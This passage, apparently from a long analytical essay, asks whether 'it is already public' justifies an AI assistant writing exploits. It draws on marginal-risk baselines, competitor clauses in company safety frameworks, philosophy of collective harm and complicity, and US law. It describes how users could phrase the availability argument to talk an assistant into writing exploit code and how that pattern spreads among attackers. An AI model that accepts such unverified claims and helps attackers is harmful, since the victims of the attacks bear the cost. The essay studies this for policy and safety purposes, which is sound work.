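4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, by comparing what these attackers achieve with the assistant and without it.
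5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk. Administrators might be able to switch off the vulnerable feature until they can install the patch, for instance.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An analyst may be assuming that nobody else will publish an exploit next week.

The bare availability argument covers only part of the second step. The fact that a description is public is some evidence about the existing risk, but it doesn't show how many people can use the description. Anyone who relies on this argument also treats all attackers alike and assumes the answer to the fourth step without giving evidence for it.

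Some of the skipped steps could support the user's case. If nearly every server already has the patch, a working exploit does little damage even if it was hard to write. An administrator who pointed this out would have a better argument than "it's already public".

People who warn about misuse skip steps too. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of the risks of open models and found the analysis incomplete in six. For example, researchers may show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information is on the internet.

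In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in one area of cybersecurity, automated vulnerability detection. That judgment does not settle the opening request, because it concerned finding flaws rather than exploiting known ones, and they insist on analyzing each threat separately. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. Mythos Preview's results with Firefox and Windows patches make the second assumption much less safe.

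They also acknowledge that the six steps are not a complete way to decide whether to release a model, because the steps do not weigh benefits against risks. In the invented example of 1,000 askers, the six steps would leave out the 990 honest ones.

### Before AI and after AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two baselines that developers often leave unspecified. A **pre-AI baseline** is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A **post-AI baseline** also includes the models already available, especially those that most enable harm.

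Step 2 of the user's argument, that whoever wants the attack can get it without the assistant, means something different under each baseline. On a pre-AI baseline, it means that attackers could manage with books, search engines and one another. On a post-AI baseline, it may mean only that another chatbot would write the exploit. The second claim is much easier to establish in late 2026, but it can be true even if AI has made the attack far easier than it used to be.

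A pre-AI baseline is harder to measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method that first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. But the historical record gets older every year. Trials with an internet-only group have a similar problem, because search engines now show answers written by AI. Unless researchers block these answers, the internet-only group is partly a post-AI baseline.

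### Five small steps

The choice of baseline matters most when many models come out one after another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 would-be attackers could turn a certain kind of advisory into a working exploit without AI. Five companies then release models in turn, and each model lets 40 more attackers succeed than the best model before it. Every company releases a model only if it adds no more than 50 successes.

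| | Attackers who succeed | Added over the previous best | Added over the pre-AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | – | – |
| Release 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Release 2 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Release 3 | 140 | 40 | 120 |
| Release 4 | 180 | 40 | 160 |
| Release 5 | 220 | 40 | 200 |

All five releases pass when each is compared with the previous best model, but the second would already fail if compared with the pre-AI level. After the fifth release, 11 times as many attackers succeed as before AI, although no company has broken its rule.

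The rule is also easy to get around. A model that added 80 successes would fail, but its developer could release a weaker version first and the full version a few months later, each adding 40. More developers make the problem worse, since each gets its own allowance.

The total grows faster still if the limit is a percentage. If each release is allowed to raise the number of successes by half, the 20 could become about 152 after five releases and more than 500 after eight. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. It particularly criticizes comparing each open-weight release with the last one, because nobody can withdraw the earlier release if the total proves too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5%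 rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in those from shark attacks. That is good advice, but absolute increases also add up, as the table shows.

The pre-AI column also has a weakness. It does not show what the fifth company would achieve by withholding its model, in which case 180 attackers would still succeed. The post-AI baseline is right for estimating what a single release changes, but the pre-AI baseline is needed to see how much risk all the models have added together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how organizations in established risk management first set criteria for acceptable risk and then judge the measured risk against them. A company that looks only at the risk added by the latest release has no such limit on the total.

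Choosing a baseline is also harder when several assistants are available at the same time, because their separate contributions may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose an attacker cannot succeed alone, and each of three assistants independently has an 80% chance of giving a working answer. Two assistants give the attacker a 96% chance, and the third raises it to 99.2%. Each developer would be right that its own assistant adds only 3.2 percentage points to what the other two provide. Those contributions total 9.6 points, but if all three assistants refused, the attacker's chance would fall by 99.2 points.

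### Competitors in company safety frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen AI companies had published safety frameworks describing how they will assess and limit the most serious risks from their models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the British research institute GovAI, found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The brief quotes the clauses summarized here.

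| Company | What its framework allowed or considered in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
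| Meta | Counts a model as "critical" only if the threat would not materialize without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers uplift beyond available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers uplift beyond other public research or existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's wording is the most permissive if read literally. Two equally dangerous models would both escape the "critical" category, because an attacker denied one could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

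OpenAI attached the most conditions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, before adjusting its safeguards it would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition prevents OpenAI from setting a new minimum for others to match, but it would still let every company weaken its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

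Williams and colleagues think companies will often be unable to make these comparisons reliably. A company has to know what a rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how lowering its own safeguards would change the total risk, but rivals keep some safeguards confidential. Anthropic could not say definitively whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed a danger threshold. A company that would save money by lowering its safeguards also has a reason to make guesses that favor lowering them.

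This objection is strongest for rival hosted models, whose safeguards outsiders can only partly observe. It applies less to open-weight models, which anyone can download and test.

Williams and colleagues also point out that some risks grow with the number of users. If two assistants give equally bad health advice, more people get hurt when both are in use than when only one is. An attacker who already has a working exploit, by contrast, gains little from a second copy. But this holds only if the attacker knows about the other model and can easily switch to it, and if the two models are no more useful together than either is alone. They doubt all three conditions, especially the last.

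Their remaining worry is that standards will erode. One careless developer could cause others to lower their safeguards quickly, or many small reductions could add up without anyone noticing. They contrast the competitor clauses, under which a company takes a less careful rival as its reference, with a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway that follows this principle has to keep up with good practice.

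Some evidence suggests that frameworks do get weaker. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through revisions of the companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under a strict standard, the companies' accounts of their revisions missed 64% of the material changes, and they left out weakenings more often than strengthenings. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the data independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The study does not establish that competition caused the weakening, but it does suggest that outsiders could easily miss a gradual decline.

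### What changed in 2026

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency". The October 2024 version widened this to the clause in the table, and in February 2026 the company replaced the whole structure. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and will add some stronger safeguards only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections but dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

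Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments that other developers did not share. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to think it better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They note that the old clause gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

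The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses both kinds of baseline. For help with novel chemical and biological weapons, the company compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, which is Alaga and Chen's pre-AI baseline. When deciding whether to go ahead with a model, it may also consider the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. If industry-wide risk is high and this comparison plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', and both its board and an oversight trust must approve. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is limited.

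This is roughly what Alaga and Chen recommend on disclosure, and it keeps the total visible. However, the policy does not commit Anthropic to stop at any particular total if less careful rivals continue. In the five-release example, readers would learn about the 200 extra successes, but the sixth release could still go ahead.

The other companies seem to have changed less. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate legal compliance framework that May, it called its *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the clause about rivals, "the foundation" of its approach. Zhu counts only two versions of the *Preparedness Framework*, and Williams and colleagues quote the second, from April 2025. Google released a new version of its framework in April. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the two main changes were to track some risks earlier and to raise the security standard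 for misuse risks, neither of which concerns competitors. Meta and Microsoft have each revised their first frameworks once. Zhu found more than one labeled version for seven developers, but not for Amazon. Version numbers are not conclusive, though, because Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with changed text under the same label or address.

### The case for counting open-weight models

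The case for a post-AI baseline is clearest when an open-weight model can already write the exploit. People who have downloaded the model can keep using it whatever other developers decide, so a hosted assistant's refusal mostly inconveniences administrators. A company that compared everything with what was available in 2023 might keep restricting help that had long been available to everyone.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues accept much of this reasoning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in the result. They write that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". They want the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the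 best closed ones, standard testing for those that equal them, and lighter measures for those well below them.

However, the best closed model is a poor measure of what attackers can get. Suppose it could write a certain exploit, but its safeguards block 95% of attempts to obtain it. A somewhat less capable open model whose safeguards anyone can remove might help attackers much more. This baseline also rises as the best closed models improve, so a model that would have needed intensive testing a year ago might need only light measures today, even if defenses have not improved.

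Tse and colleagues partly guard against both problems. They tell developers to test what a model can do after someone deliberately removes its safeguards, and to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also cite a warning in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that small increases in risk can compound across releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own, so they want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. Even a framework written partly by an open-weight developer, then, does not treat the post-AI comparison as sufficient.

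Some critics reject marginal risk as a standard. They compare AI companies with a careless laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argue that a second laboratory, just as careless, would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. The comparison is persuasive for accidents, because two such laboratories nearly double the danger, but less so for an exploit that attackers can already get from an open-weight model, because a second source may only replace the first without adding to the harm.

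The critics' point about coordination is harder to answer. When each developer takes the others' behavior as given, none considers what would happen if they all held back. In the example of the three assistants, holding back together is worth 99.2 points to the public. Defenders can reply that no single company controls what the others do. Anthropic makes this argument in its policy, adding that careful developers who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research while the least careful set the pace. That is a reason for a company to seek regulation or agreements as well as to continue.

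Refusals also harm honest users less than this defense implies. If attackers can easily switch to an open-weight model, so can many honest users. Hugging Face's staff did so when hosted models refused to analyze the attack on the company's systems. A small organization may lack the hardware or skill to run a large model, but so may a novice criminal. Anyone who assumes that attackers can switch more easily than defenders needs evidence for it.

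### Counting another assistant's answer

An assistant may reasonably consider what other models would answer, but only to the extent that malicious askers would actually use those models. In the invented example, two of ten malicious askers succeed alone and five succeed with the assistant's help. Suppose four would succeed if all ten used another model. The assistant then appears to add only one success. But if one of the two people the other model could help has never heard of it, only three succeed without the assistant, so the assistant adds two successes.

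The developer can make this comparison much better than the assistant can. It can send the same request to other models and check whether their code works, as Anthropic did with the demonstration that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. An assistant in the middle of a conversation usually has only the user's claim that another chatbot would help, and an attacker can make that claim as easily as an administrator can. The assistant also doesn't know whether the user already has part of the attack from another model and needs only the rest, in which case the two models together would provide something that neither would have provided alone.

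It also matters what kind of model the other one is. An open-weight model that writes a working exploit will still be able to write it next year, so a developer can count on attackers having that help. A rival's hosted assistant may answer today and refuse tomorrow, because its developer can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. (California's SB 53 excludes both from its comparison.)

Counting hosted assistants in the baseline can also make the reasoning circular. Suppose several developers tell their assistants to write an exploit whenever some other assistant would. The assistants would be following this rule whether they all refused or all answered. One careless release would be enough to switch them from refusing to answering. They would keep answering even after the careless developer fixed its model, because each could still cite the others.

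Developers can avoid this by counting only help that no company can withdraw. Under that rule, availability could justify an assistant writing the exploit if its developer had confirmed that novices can run an open-weight model that writes an equally effective one. A rival chatbot that is currently less strict would not be enough.

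## Whether it matters morally that someone else would have helped

Suppose a developer has confirmed that any novice can run an open-weight model that writes an equally good exploit. The first three steps of the user's argument are then true, and only step 4 remains in dispute, the moral premise that helping is permitted if it adds no harm. Philosophers have argued about this premise for about fifty years, mostly using examples unrelated to computers.

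### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a chemist called George who has just finished a doctorate and cannot find work. George is in poor health, and his wife's job strains their family, which includes small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. When George objects to such weapons, the older man replies that the research will go on without George, and that the post would go to someone with no scruples who would probably push the work faster.

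Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, would tell George to take the job, because his family would gain and the research would go more slowly. George's excuse is better than the user's because George would reduce the harm, whereas the user claims only that the assistant would not increase it.

Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong. Utilitarianism holds people equally responsible for what they do and what they fail to prevent, so George would be as responsible for his rival's zealous work as for his own. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the central commitments of his life. Williams argues that George loses his integrity if he must give up that commitment whenever other people's plans change the calculation.

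This argument is similar to Anthropic's comment that handing over dangerous instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude. But George's commitments come from his own life, while Anthropic chose the character it wanted Claude to have. So Anthropic still has to explain why a character that refuses is better than one that helps, and it can't do that by appealing to the character it chose.

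### Bandits, beans and torturers

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) says that most people do not take the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously. Yet he thinks it is very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. He separates it from the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

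Glover's best-known example is about the second excuse. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats a different villager's lunch. Before the next raid they begin to have moral doubts, so this time each bandit takes one baked bean from every villager's bowl of 100. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit claims to have done no harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answers with a *principle of divisibility*: if it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it.

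This argument applies to an assistant that saves each of many attackers only a few minutes. It doesn't apply to George, because the laboratory will hire his rival if he stays at home, whereas a bandit who stays at home leaves one more bean in every bowl.

Parfit (1984) gives a harsher version in *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a dial a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the pain is severe. In a second case, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the dial once for every one of the thousand victims. Each victim's dial still turns a thousand times, so the victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act does no harm by itself.

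Parfit applies the same idea to a case closer to the user's. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. But the victim would have lived if neither had fired, so Parfit says that they harm him together. On his account, the group that causes a harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

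With a published attack, the smallest group that could have prevented the harm is the attacker alone, who could have chosen not to attack. The test therefore applies to assistants only if we take the attacker's plan as given and consider only the helpers. Two hosted assistants that both write the exploit are then like the two gunmen. But if an open-weight model can also write it, the two assistants could not have prevented the attack even by both refusing, and Parfit's reasoning gives no ground for blaming them.

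Parfit also accepts that other people's willingness to act can matter. In another of his examples, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. I could be one of the four, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people on my own. If I went, a fifth person would take my place at the mine. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share of the lives saved, I should stay, because my share would be 25. Parfit says I should save the ten, since the miners will live either way. "Someone else will do it" is thus a good reason for leaving a rescue to others, and people who reject it as an excuse for doing harm need to explain the difference.

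### Kagan and Nefsky

Kagan (2011) wrote a long reaction to Parfit's chapter, arguing that consequentialists can condemn such acts without appealing to sets. One of his examples is a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases of a chicken change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a new order. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase will do so should expect

$$\tfrac{1}{25} \times 25 = 1$$

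more chicken to suffer. "It makes no difference" is probably true of any one purchase, but it is the wrong thing to consider, because the small chance of a large effect makes up for all the purchases that have none.

Kagan thinks the torturers' case works the same way. If we asked a victim after every turn of the dial how much it hurt, the last answer would differ from the first, so the answer would have to change at some point. Some turn must therefore make a difference, and no torturer can be sure it won't be his.

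Julia Nefsky replied the same year that this doesn't follow. "Severe pain" may have no sharp boundary, just as no single grain makes a few grains of sand a heap, so there may be no turn that triggers anything. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialist side by arguing that people misdescribe these cases, and that either many of the acts each do a very small harm or a few of them trigger a large change, with much the same expected harm either way.

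Kagan's arithmetic also faces a practical objection. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the expected effect of one more act may be much smaller than the average effect of all of them. A supply chain with enough slack absorbs small changes in demand, so a shopper's chance of triggering an order may be far below one in 25. Similarly, if assistants wrote a million exploits and attackers used a thousand of them, each answer would not necessarily have added a thousandth of an attack, because some of those attackers had other sources.

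Most of this debate is about what Nefsky calls the problem of collective impact in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023). The problem arises when people could avoid or reduce a serious harm if enough of them made a certain choice, but no single person's choice seems to make a difference. In earlier work, Nefsky argued that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome might still not happen because too few people act that way. For example, one person's vote can help a candidate win comfortably if people did not know beforehand that the candidate would win.

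The user's argument that someone else would have helped has two versions, depending on where else attackers can get the exploit. If they can get it only from hosted assistants, then enough refusals would stop some of them, and each assistant's refusal can contribute even if it isn't decisive. If they can get it from a model running on their own computers, no number of refusals would stop them, so any remaining objection to helping must rest on something other than the collective impact of refusing.

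### Sharing in a wrong without adding to it

The main candidate for why helping could still be wrong is **complicity**, or sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, however little difference their own part makes. His central example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed behind, but Kutz holds each of them accountable because each meant to do his share.

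On this account, fewer helpers are complicit than it first seems, because complicity depends on what the helper intends. A getaway driver means to take part in the robbery, so he is complicit even if another driver was waiting. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a stranger does not mean to take part in a burglary, and an assistant that writes an exploit for an unknown administrator is much more like the shopkeeper.

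The physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin require less in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that it is enough for helpers to contribute to a wrong when they know, or ought to know, that they are doing so, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. The contribution must be one that could have been essential, even if it turned out not to be. An exploit from an assistant could meet this condition even if the attacker also had an open-weight model, since that model's code might not have worked.

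Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends among other things on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper knows and how central the help is. They also think complicity is sometimes justified. After the Rwandan genocide, for example, aid agencies fed refugees who needed food, even though the killers controlled the camps and benefited from the aid.

Consequentialists object that complicity gives people a reason to keep their hands clean at others' expense. If George refuses the job, his family stays poor and the weapons may be developed sooner, and his main gain is not having made them himself. Glover calls the attitude behind such refusals the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him.

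In the invented example of 1,000 askers, 990 were honest, and the help was worth $200 to each of them. If the help added no attacks, refusing everyone would cost honest people $198,000 and protect nobody. That figure is probably too high, because honest askers could use the open-weight model too. But even a much smaller loss seems a lot to impose on them so that the assistant can avoid involvement with ten attackers it cannot identify. So for an ordinary software flaw, complicity with unknown attackers is a weak reason to refuse when the help adds no attacks. It is a stronger reason when the assistant knows what the asker plans to do.

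### What American law says about availability

American law makes a similar distinction. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Congress asked the Justice Department to study how easily people could get instructions for making bombs. The US Department of Justice (1997) found them very easy to get. A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 relevant publications, and one website listed more than 110 texts.

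Congress passed a law anyway in 1999, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes. It bans teaching people to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so, but only if the teacher or distributor intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular person receiving it intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The statute has no exception for instructions that are already public.

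The department concluded that the First Amendment almost certainly prevents the government from banning the general publication of bomb-making manuals, partly because a ban achieves little when the same information is in encyclopedias. But it did not think that public availability protects someone who helps a particular criminal. In its example, a professor may show a bank's blueprints to architecture students, but a person who gives them to robbers to help with a robbery is an accomplice if the robbery takes place, even if the blueprints came "from a textbook, from city hall, or from the newspaper".

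James Perry murdered three people for pay, following instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual that Paladin Enterprises sold openly. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. A lower court dismissed the suit on First Amendment grounds, but in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997) the Fourth Circuit allowed it to go ahead. It held that a speaker who means to assist crime is not protected "simply because he may have disseminated his message to a wide audience".

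However, to get a ruling on the First Amendment alone, Paladin had made the unusual concession, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The Fourth Circuit said that the First Amendment might sometimes rule out liability when a publisher merely foresees misuse, and that its decision did not threaten broadcasters whose audiences copy a crime they have seen. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided what it had actually intended.

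The statute and the case are therefore poor guides to the opening request. The statute does not cover software exploits, and an assistant that helps an unknown administrator neither intends a crime nor knows of one. The statute and the case do show that in American law, the fact that information is already available is a reason not to punish someone for publishing it to a general audience, but is no defense for knowingly helping a particular criminal.

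OpenAI has made the availability argument about a real crime. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into the company over ChatGPT's exchanges with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that ChatGPT had given factual answers with information "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything illegal. Uthmeier said that a person who gave the same answers would face a murder charge, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Under the Justice Department's reasoning, neither statement settles the matter, because much depends on what OpenAI intended or knew. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has also asked a federal court to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting, arguing in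 part that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

### One answer given to everyone

George is deciding about a single job, but an assistant's answer works more like a policy, as Anthropic points out. The assistant can therefore say that its answer makes no difference only if that is true of all its answers to similar requests taken together.

Williams considered whether utilitarians could tell George to refuse because of the precedent he would set, and he thought this effect was too limited to rescue their position. People who copy George in the same circumstances are also doing what utilitarians recommend, so his example does damage only if others follow it in cases where it doesn't apply. An assistant's answer can have a wider effect without anyone copying it, because the same model is already answering the other requests.

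Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask for exploits for published flaws and 1% of them, or 10,000, are malicious. The assistant's help makes no difference to 99.9% of the malicious askers, who would succeed or fail regardless, but the other 0.1%, or 10 people, succeed only because of it. Any one answer then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an extra attack, which most people would call no difference at all, yet answering all million requests leads to ten extra attacks. For there to be fewer than one, the user's claim that the assistant's help makes no difference would have to be true of more than 99.99% of the malicious askers.

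None of this refutes someone who believes the added harm is exactly zero, since a million times zero is still zero. But they need stronger evidence for that belief. It is plausible that one attacker could easily find the information elsewhere, but much harder to establish that all but one in 10,000 could.

The dispute between Kagan and Nefsky also matters less here than it does for shoppers. They disagree about what to say to a person who controls one small act among thousands, whereas the developer of an assistant controls all of its answers. If one man pressed all thousand buttons in Parfit's example, he would clearly have hurt people, and we wouldn't need a theory of sets or triggers to explain why. So a developer who cares only about consequences already has to judge the policy as a whole, because training the assistant to follow it is a single decision.

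If the assistant can confirm that a reliable exploit for this flaw is in common use, it can follow a narrow policy of helping only in such cases. If it helps on the user's word alone, its policy is to help anyone who says the attack is public, even if no working code exists.

Users also learn which arguments an assistant will accept. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), lecture notes that cover Glover's essay, raises the worry that people would rationalize terrible behavior with specious claims that it makes no difference. One suggested solution is to keep the idea "esoteric", known only to a few. That would hardly work for an assistant, because users tell each other what works, and attackers would soon open with any sentence that got it to write exploit code.

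### When the asker states a purpose

Suppose the user pastes in the same advisory but adds that they want to break into a former employer's server. The exploit would be the same program and just as available elsewhere. Most people would still say the assistant should refuse. OpenAI takes the same position in its rule about the volume of a spherical bomb.

The formula for expected added harm explains part of this. The user's statement raises the malicious share from 1%, as in the first invented example, to nearly 100%, so the expected added harm of one answer rises about a hundredfold. But if the help adds nothing, the expected added harm stays at zero whatever the user says.

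Even then, the statement weakens the case for helping. That case rested on the 990 honest askers, and hardly any honest people announce that they want to break into a stranger's server. Refusing would now do little harm to innocent people, so the complaint about clean hands loses most of its force. Complicity also becomes a much stronger reason to refuse. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the assistant would now be contributing knowingly, like the person who hands blueprints to the robbers.

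A stated bad intention is stronger evidence than a stated good one. Attackers have an obvious reason to pose as administrators, but few people have a reason to invent a criminal purpose, although some are joking, writing fiction or testing the safeguards. Refusing because the user has stated a criminal purpose may not prevent much, since the user can open a new conversation and leave the purpose out. That would be a serious objection if preventing this attack were the only reason to refuse, but it has less force if the assistant is refusing to take part knowingly.

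### The user, the developer and the assistant

An assistant's help does not reduce the responsibility of a user who breaks into a server, but other people can be responsible too. Blaming one person more for a harm doesn't require blaming another less. Both of Parfit's gunmen are fully to blame for the death, and a user and a developer could both be seriously to blame for the same attack.

The developer is responsible for the policy because it decides which requests the assistant answers, can change the policy if tests show that the answers add harm, and earns money from the answers. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing ChatGPT as "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use every day for legitimate purposes. That is a fair point about the benefits of answering, but with so many users,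 a small mistake in the policy affects a very large number of conversations.

Whether an AI assistant can be responsible for anything is disputed, and current law does not treat it as a person. It still makes sense to judge its conduct separately from its developer's, because the two have different information. The assistant reads the sentence about the former employer's server, which the developer's staff will probably never see. The developer knows roughly how many of the people asking are malicious and how much the model helps them, which the assistant cannot work out from one conversation. An assistant that helps after reading a confession has acted wrongly, even if the developer's policy was sound. The developer is at fault if the assistant follows a policy that was never tested and helps an attacker who showed no sign of bad intent.

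This division raises a legal question that Congress did not have to face in 1999. Under 842(p), a person or company can be guilty of giving weapons instructions to someone while "knowing that such person intends" to use them for a violent crime. If a user tells an assistant about such a plan and no employee reads the conversation, it is unclear whether the company legally knows about it.
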